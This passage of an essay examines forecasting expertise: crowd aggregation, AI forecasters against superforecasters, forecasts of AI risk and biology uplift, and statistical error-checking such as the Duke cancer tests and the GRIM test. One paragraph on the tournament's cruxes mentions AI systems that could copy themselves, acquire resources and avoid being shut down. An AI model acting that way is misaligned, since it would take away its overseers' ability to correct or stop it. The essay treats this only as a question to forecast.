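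But that method combined forecasts from a pool that included ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, and the researchers had picked it as the most accurate of many methods after seeing the results. Goldstein and colleagues replied that several other methods came within 2 per cent of it, so picking the winner probably did not matter much. The way of combining forecasts mattered far more, because volunteers from the same project could come out ahead of the analysts, level with them or behind them depending on the method. Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, point out that when the volunteers traded in a prediction market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts' market. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

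### How aggregation produces the gap

The winning method, All Surveys Logit, combined people's latest forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological profiles. It then "extremized" the result by pushing the combined probability towards 0 or 1.

Extremizing helps because an average is often too cautious. Imagine two forecasters who both start at 50 per cent. Each hears a different piece of news, unrelated to the other's, and moves to 70 per cent. Their average is 70 per cent, but a person who had heard both pieces of news would be more confident than that. The odds would be (7/3) × (7/3), or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84 per cent. A common formula makes this adjustment to an average p:

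p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, the adjustment turns 0.7 into 0.84. If such events do happen 84 per cent of the time, it lowers the expected Brier score (on the 0-to-1 scale) by 14 per cent, from 0.152 to 0.131, although neither forecaster has learned anything new. If both had heard the same news, the adjustment would make the forecast overconfident. The best value of a therefore depends on how much forecasters' information overlaps, and the project's statisticians tuned it.

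The analysts' market had none of this help. A market can also combine information, but it needs many active traders, and secrecy limits who can take part. A fair comparison would apply the same algorithm to the analysts' own probabilities, but nobody has published one. Leech and Yagudin think the difference in technique explains part of the 34.7 per cent gap.

There is some indirect evidence on the other side. In the project's fourth year the superforecasters had their own prediction market, and Good Judgment found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between that market and All Surveys Logit. If the algorithm beat the analysts' market one year and the superforecasters' market matched the algorithm the next, superforecasters might well have beaten the analysts in a contest between two markets. But the two comparisons used different questions, and finding no significant difference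 doesn't show that the two were equally accurate. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say only that this is as close as the available data come to an answer.

It is also unclear how well the analysts' market represented specialists. Mandel (2019) notes in *Too soon to tell* that the participants were a small, self-selected group. The questions covered the whole world, while analysts tend to specialise. In the discussion under Leech and Yagudin's review, a co-author of a white paper on government forecasting asked whether the market showed what experts know, or what an expert on the Horn of Africa thinks about the rouble. The volunteers' market drew level with the analysts' market, which showed that people without classified information could match a group that had it. This leaves open whether the volunteers could match the analysts who work on each question for a living.

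### Crowds of forecasters and crowds of experts

Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that could settle whether top forecasters beat experts. They are 99 per cent sure that top forecasters beat the public and 95 per cent sure that they beat simple models. The studies often had too few experts to produce a good combined forecast, or had experts whose aim was not accuracy alone. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Forecasters had an advantage of about 3 per cent in the only study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues on forecasting disease.

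An advantage that small would hardly justify ignoring the specialists, though it would be a considerable achievement for people without medical training. Leech and Yagudin also suggest, with only 33 per cent confidence, that specialists need only basic forecasting training and a willingness to forecast regularly to match the best forecasters. If they are right, specialists can easily learn much of the method. The fact that a 45-minute course helps for a year also suggests this.

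Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the research in the review did not include superforecasters, so it could not show how they compare with experts. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the 34.7 per cent figure. Good Judgment has since corrected imprecise wording on its website, and Leech and Yagudin changed a passage that had credited the result to superforecasters. Hatch thinks forecasters and experts do best together. The white paper's co-author valued forecasting platforms mainly as a more reliable way than a PhD to identify experts.

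### AI systems against the best human forecasters

The same AI forecasting system can answer questions about wars, interest rates and football. It still draws on subject knowledge, because the underlying language models have learned from text about almost every field and most systems also search for recent news. The leading system on one benchmark, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, retrieves up-to-date material and combines the forecasts of several models, much as a crowd forecast combines those of several people.

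That benchmark is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41 per cent of the time. Progress was faster than the Institute had expected, as its earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated parity for November 2026.

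The superforecasters' results in this comparison date from 2024. Since the latest systems answered none of the same questions, the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it accepts that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, although discussion and updating are central to their method. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the table above supports its point about teams. A reader of the Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark favours humans because it compares a single AI system with the median of a crowd. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December.

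Another difficulty is that on questions taken from prediction platforms, where Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the systems could see the current market price. Good Judgment notes that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In August, Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 entrants, human or machine, had reliably beaten the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An entrant could thus do well on these questions by copying the market, so the ranking provides little evidence of who would have found the answer without it.

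The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids several of these problems by giving humans and AI systems the same questions at the same time and hiding the humans' answers. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions. The lead was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −2.37 to 4.87), and it was down from 20 points a year earlier (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. By the summer season, the team's lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, and only four professionals beat every bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

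In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on political questions. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, and he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that he thought they were close to competing with the best humans. He works with a company that builds such systems, but readers can check the ranking on the public leaderboard.

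Together, these results put AI systems about level with the best human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions. This is strong evidence that one general procedure, with access to the news, can work across many subjects. It is less certain that it works for other kinds of question. Governments often want conditional forecasts, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

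## Forecasters and specialists predicting AI and its risks

A forecast of whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 can't be scored in time to be useful, so anyone who makes one has to justify it another way. AI researchers can cite their knowledge of the technology, and superforecasters can cite their record on other questions. In 2022, Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger asked both groups the same questions, some of which now have answers.

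### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or extinction risk in general. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger explains that the organisers spent about six months on definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

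Participants first made their own forecasts, then joined teams in which they read each other's reasons, argued and revised their forecasts. The organisers gave prizes for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. For questions about years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other participants will forecast.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median specialist gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, from any cause, while the median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 per cent. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and superforecasters at 0.38 per cent.

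The specialists were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Specialists were also more likely to drop out (51 per cent did, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters). One reader of the announcement suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which might raise their estimates. The wording of a question can also change estimates greatly. When the researchers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 per cent to about 1 in 15 million. Wording probably sways superforecasters and specialists less, but nobody had tested how much less.

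Four months of argument hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little risk of an embarrassing score. The second explanation also fits the findings that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run and overestimated how worried other participants were.

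Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and many of them had spent years discussing forecasts together. Their advantage may reflect familiarity with their colleagues' views rather than skill at predicting AI.

### Eight weeks with the strongest disagreement

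One participant blamed the format, saying that a comment thread is a poor place to change anyone's mind about something so complicated. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive version, with video calls as well as written discussion. It recruited 22 people because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

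At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse without recovery) was 0.10 per cent, and the concerned group's was 25 per cent. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

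The researchers also asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning events that would change people's minds if they happened by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The expected change was small partly because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1 per cent chance. They said it would raise their estimate from about 0.1 to 1 per cent, so the possibility moved their expected view by about 0.01 × 0.9, or less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

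The two sides agreed on much else. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important thinking. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that within the next thousand years AI would do something terrible, such as halving the population or making life miserable for most people. They differed mostly about when. The concerned group's median estimate of the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

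The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that many species, such as large mammals, died out after a more intelligent one arrived. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Neither training in probability nor knowing how to build a language model shows which starting point is right.

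### The questions that now have answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and specialists were both much more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

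However, the specialists did better on AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test across many school and university subjects, and QuALITY is a reading comprehension test.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
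| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

To estimate how much this should raise our trust in the specialists, we can divide their probability by the superforecasters' in each row. The Olympiad result favours the specialists by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. The four results are far from independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this raised all four scores together. The combined evidence is therefore much weaker than the roughly 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the four ratios, and perhaps not much stronger than a single row. The specialists were also surprised, but less than the superforecasters were.

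Specialists have not always predicted AI progress better than professional forecasters. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7 per cent on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. Progress was much faster than they predicted. They underestimated it again in the contest for 2023, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI experts underestimated it even more.

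Individual participants in the persuasion tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough for the crowd to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. Anyone who cites a general skill at forecasting AI should therefore be able to show that it beats extending the current trend.

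For claims about catastrophe, the most important result is that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy is the only kind of record anyone can have here, because we can't check a forecast of extinction. If the most accurate participants had mostly given low estimates, or mostly high ones, that would have been a reason to lean the same way. Instead they disagreed about as much as everyone else. A good record on short-run questions is a reason to trust someone's answers to other short-run questions, but not a reason to believe their risk estimate of 0.38 per cent over somebody else's 3 per cent.

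The finding is based on only thirty-eight questions, and the participants' scores were close together, so a modest correlation could easily have gone unnoticed. More questions resolve in 2030. For now, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers versus superforecasters.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

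Superforecasters did better in a test of a more practical question. Many people worry that AI could help someone with no training make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with the laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked without instruction in a real laboratory, trying to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025.

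Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' prediction | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents' prediction | 12% | 27% |
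| Virologists' prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate group, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, who knew most about the work. The 15 people who forecast the trial's results most accurately included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though no one tested this. The people who ran the trial were also too optimistic, having planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent.

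The statistical evidence for the ranking is weak. Parry and colleagues compared superforecasters with all the other experts and found p-values of 0.73 for the internet group and 0.24 for the AI group, so gaps this large could easily be due to chance. The virologists' high forecast for the AI group came closer to significance (p = 0.065). When the researchers repeatedly resampled the respondents, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75 per cent of the samples.

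Which group came closest also depends on the measure. The trial was about how much AI helps, and on that question the superforecasters no longer have an advantage. Their medians imply that AI would double the success rate, whereas the virologists' imply an increase of a third. Because only nine people finished all three main tasks, four with AI and five without, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made a novice 1.32 times as likely to complete the three main ones, which is almost exactly the virologists' ratio. But the plausible range ran from 0.69 to 2.35, so the superforecasters' doubling is also consistent with the data. The superforecasters were clearly right that very few novices would succeed at all.

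Accuracy here was again only weakly related to opinions about the larger risk. The respondents' median estimate was a 0.3 per cent chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Among the 15 most accurate respondents it was 0.18 per cent, a small difference given how widely opinions varied. When respondents learned the results, 26 lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change them and nine raised them.

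### Do superforecasters expect too little change?

A tendency to predict little change could explain superforecasters' results on both the Olympiad and the laboratory questions. It would make their forecasts less accurate when a technology improves quickly and more accurate when it disappoints. Their results would then reflect this tendency rather than any special insight into AI or biology.

The climate questions in the persuasion tournament support this. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters were less so. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the specialists expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Superforecasters also predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the specialists predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.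 The sceptics in the follow-up study, most of them superforecasters, said they assumed the world would change slowly. That assumption is sensible on average, given how well the no-change rule did on the 38 questions.

Other evidence fits less well. Participants in the tournament also forecast how fast spending on the largest AI training runs would grow, and *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their answers with estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected growth of 6 to 11 per cent a year and specialists 6 to 20 per cent, while Epoch estimated 34 to 91 per cent. The superforecasters were more cautious than the specialists, but both groups seem to have expected little change compared with Epoch.

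The same is true of an earlier study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most people in both groups said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched that team by April 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, though nearly everyone overestimated it in the laboratory trial a few months later.

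The difference may be due more to the two tasks than to the two kinds of forecaster. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. In the laboratory, novices had to handle cells and notice when an answer was wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Someone who knew that AI was improving quickly on tests would still have had to learn how poorly test scores predict performance in the laboratory.

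### Surveys of AI progress since 2025

If superforecasters are too cautious, people who expect rapid progress might do better. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that this would end extremely badly.

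They were good at forecasting test scores. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They were also close on a machine learning research test, but their forecasts were somewhat too high for a programming test and too low for a computer use test. Their worst miss was on a cybersecurity test, where they predicted 62 per cent and the best model scored 82.

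They did less well outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey, but Epoch calculates that most of them would still have guessed too low with a correct one. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it did. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did.

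Even enthusiasts underestimated how fast the business would grow. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not significant. As in the persuasion tournament, the short-run record gives us little reason to prefer either side's long-run view.

The Forecasting Research Institute collects monthly forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 specialists from universities, companies and policy organisations, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the first three surveys, specialists and superforecasters mostly agreed, though the specialists expected slightly more progress.

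By spring 2026, even that small difference had reversed on some questions. The table gives medians from two Forecasting Research Institute reports, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 70% | 62% |
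| Chance that the US, UK or EU restricts the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that most panellists agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists | 80% | 80% |
| Year this happens, if it does | 2047 | 2050 |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success | 2028 | 2030 |

Artificial general intelligence here means a system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. The superforecasters had also changed their minds more than the specialists. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter to society by 2040, their average rose by 0.39 in nine months, while the specialists' rose by 0.20. The superforecasters seem to have started with a cautious estimate and revised it in response to evidence, which is roughly what forecasters' training recommends,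 rather than held a fixed belief that little will change.

The old disagreement may remain, because the questions in the table are much less extreme than extinction. Accidents that kill 50 people are not unusual, and people can agree that one is likely while differing tenfold on the probability of human extinction. The Institute's report puts the specialists' median probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the world's population by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. A large part of the risk estimate therefore depends on a forecast of technical progress, and both groups have a record of underestimating its speed. In spring 2026 they expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year, but a model had already reached three hours and six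 minutes by May. The Olympiad gold and the virology test result also came sooner, and the AI companies' revenue grew larger, than most forecasters thought likely. Specialists made the same error, so a lack of subject knowledge does not explain it.

The specialists also disagreed widely. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems. The median specialist said 60 per cent, but a quarter said more than 81 per cent and another quarter said less than 30. A single specialist's answer may therefore be very different from the panel's median.

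### Forecasting without a base rate

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think forecasts of extinction from AI lack both a class of similar events and a reliable theory to base them on, which is a deeper problem than bias in either direction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers have never seen a large asteroid hit, but they can estimate the risk because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. People have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither is evidence about whether we can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

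That leaves the forecaster's judgment, and judgments differ widely. In the persuasion tournament, a quarter of AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecast of this kind isn't one, though they don't object to such forecasts as research.

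Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good forecasting record can't show that someone's estimates of rare events are reliable. Suppose forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too, but never goes below 1 per cent, even when the true figure is one in a million. G greatly exaggerates rare dangers, yet the two score almost the same on ordinary questions, because the Brier penalty for saying 1 per cent about an event that doesn't happen is only 0.01², or 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring better.

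That figure depends on F and G answering different questions, most of them about events that aren't rare. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1 per cent, a similar calculation gives about 800 questions. Detecting the exaggeration would then be difficult but possible. Karger says in the interview that most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20 and 80 per cent, so it would be worth testing forecasters on rare events that do resolve, such as particular kinds of industrial accident. But even if a forecaster did well on 800 such questions, that skill might not carry over to predicting extinction by AI, which is not much like an industrial accident.

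Molly Hickman, who had worked on the persuasion tournament and was by then at Metaculus, points out in her reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), that people who refuse to give a number still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a risk as "negligible", a word that readers will understand in very different ways. Giving a number also lets people show how new evidence would change their minds. For example, one person might put the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10 per cent. After a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, the first might move to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2 per cent. The attack would therefore surprise the first person and not the second, which gives them something definite to argue about.

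Hickman's best example is the invasion of Ukraine. On Metaculus, the forecast probability that Russia would invade before 2023 rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. It shows that a crowd can produce a useful number for an event that seems unique. However, these forecasters had advantages that forecasters of extinction lack. Wars between neighbours have many precedents, the forecasters could watch troops gather at the border, and they had an answer within weeks.

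She also suggests that we should be slower to believe people who call AI hype if the pace of AI progress has repeatedly surprised them. This seems right for claims about that pace, but the tournament's resolved questions have since made it doubtful for claims about catastrophe, because participants who were less surprised did not hold noticeably different views of the danger.

Hickman's and Narayanan's positions are closer than they look. Hickman thinks the warning signs that forecasters identify along the way matter more to policymakers than who gives which probability of doom. Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose questions are mostly about things that people will be able to check. If a forecaster says that AI will pass a certain test by 2028 and that passing it should worry us, others can score the prediction and argue about whether the worry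 is justified. A forecaster who says only that the risk of extinction is 0.38 per cent is asking to be trusted because of a record on other questions, and an AI researcher who says only that it is 3 per cent is doing the same.

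## Statisticians who correct other fields

Anyone with the data can check a published calculation, unlike a forecast about 2100, which nobody can check yet. Statisticians often check other fields' calculations, and sometimes they can prove a mistake while knowing little about the subject. In one case, two statisticians found that doctors were choosing cancer patients' drugs with tests that did not work.

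### The Duke cancer tests

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University announced a way to predict which chemotherapy drug would help a patient. They began with 60 types of human tumour cell that scientists grow in the laboratory to test new drugs. For each drug, they picked the cells it harmed most and those it harmed least, then looked for the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. A computer model used those genes to classify a patient's tumour as sensitive or resistant to the drug. The team reported success with seven drugs. A later paper suggested that the predictions might have raised the response rate in one group of breast cancer patients from 44 to 70 per cent.

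Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method, and two biostatisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, examined it for them. The published description was too vague to follow, so they worked backwards from the posted data and figures (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009, *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*).

For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke team had posted a file of numbers without the names of the genes or cells. Baggerly and Coombes identified the cells by comparing each row with public data, and all 8,958 rows matched perfectly. The file listed one of the cell lines, NCI/ADR-RES, as sensitive to the drug. But ADR-RES stands for "adriamycin resistant", and Adriamycin is a brand name for doxorubicin, so the labels were reversed. A model trained on reversed labels would, if it worked at all, recommend the drug to the patients it was least likely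 to help.

The samples for testing the model had other problems. Only 84 of the supposed 122 were distinct, and one appeared four times, labeled sensitive once and resistant three times. After the journal published a correction, the team posted a new list of 95 samples. Fifteen were duplicates, and six samples still had both labels.

For another drug, cisplatin, the 45 genes the team had named did not separate the sensitive cells from the resistant ones. Baggerly and Coombes moved the list by one row, in case the names had been misaligned with the numbers in a spreadsheet. The two groups then separated clearly, and the Duke team's software reproduced the published figure exactly. The shift explained 41 of the 45 entries. The other four were DNA repair genes that the paper had cited as biological support for the result, and two of them could not have come from the gene chips used in the experiment.

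The team also had a formula for combining four drugs. It added the four probabilities of success and subtracted their product. If each drug had a 50 per cent chance of working, this would give

(4 × 0.5) − 0.5⁴ = 1.94,

or a 194 per cent chance. (If the drugs worked independently, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 per cent.) The team's results all came out above 1, so they rescaled them to fit between 0 and 1.

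A person can see that a probability of 194 per cent is wrong without knowing about cancer. Baggerly and Coombes, though, already knew something of the field. They had worked on this kind of data for years and had seen similar accidents, including one in which deleting a single spreadsheet cell mislabelled about a third of a dataset. They also needed some pharmacology. Cyclophosphamide, one of the seven drugs, has no direct effect on cells in a dish because the body must first convert it into its active form, so the cells could not show who would respond to it. They thank another researcher, Aron Eklund, for comments on this point, so they seem to have borrowed some of the subject knowledge.

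They also repeated the procedure without the errors and got predictions no better than chance. This supported the stronger conclusion that the approach itself did not work. They did not say which drugs the patients should have had instead.

### How the journals and the university responded

The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) describes what happened next. *Nature Medicine* printed a letter from the two statisticians in November 2007, along with a reply in which Potti and Nevins said that nearly all the errors were clerical and had not affected the tests. The journal rejected a second letter in 2008, and two cancer journals turned down letters about later papers. By then Duke had opened three clinical trials that used the tests to choose patients' drugs. Baggerly and Coombes published their full analysis in a statistics journal in September 2009.

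That month the US National Cancer Institute, whose own reviewers had noticed discrepancies in a related proposal, contacted Duke. The university suspended the trials and asked two outside statisticians to review the tests. In November, Baggerly told Duke in a new report that all the samples in some newly posted validation data had the wrong labels. Duke's leaders withheld the report from the reviewers at Nevins's request, saying that it might bias them. The reviewers could not find a description detailed enough to repeat the work, but they still judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed", and Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

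The reviewers were statisticians too, but they had less of the evidence. They wrote that no trial was using the test for the drug pemetrexed, when one was. Ballantyne's definition of expertise, which requires both evidence and skill, explains their failure well.

Lisa McShane, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, obtained the data and code for the cisplatin test and could not reproduce the results. In June 2010 the institute told Duke to go back to the original records. Duke suspended the trials again in July, a week after a newsletter reported that Potti had misstated his credentials. A Duke statistician then found that the data supplied to the institute differed from the originals. With the correct data, the test's apparent success disappeared. The trials, which had enrolled 127 patients, had ended by February 2011.

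In 2015 federal investigators concluded that Potti had committed research misconduct. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), he had reversed the recorded responses of 24 of 133 patients in one dataset. He had also written in a grant application that 6 of 33 patients responded to a drug, when only 4 had enrolled and none had responded. Journals retracted nine papers named in the findings. Potti neither admitted nor denied misconduct. Baggerly and Coombes had shown from outside that the results were wrong, but finding that someone had altered the data required access to the original records.

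### A check that needs only the mean and the sample size

Some errors are visible without any data at all. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, use an invented study in which 28 people drink Kool-Aid, a soft drink, and then rate from 1 to 7 how far they believe that pigs can fly. The study reports a mean of 5.19. Since every rating is a whole number, the total must be one too. The two nearest possibilities are

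145 / 28 = 5.18 and 146 / 28 = 5.21,

so no set of 28 answers has a mean of 5.19. The statistician who noticed that 47 per cent of 20 patients is impossible used the same reasoning.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and found 71 with numbers they could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine datasets. All nine confirmed at least one reporting error, and two of the articles needed extensive corrections.

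The test works for means reported to two decimal places when there are fewer than 100 answers, and it becomes weaker as the number of answers rises. With 75 people, a mistyped mean has a 75 per cent chance of looking possible. The test does not show whether a study's conclusion is true, or what caused an impossible mean. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the mean could be 140/27, which rounds to 5.19, and the only error would be in the sample size. The user has to know whether the answers were whole numbers and whether everyone answered. A recent commentary, *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), discusses cases in which critics misapplied the test.

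### Fisher on smoking and lung cancer

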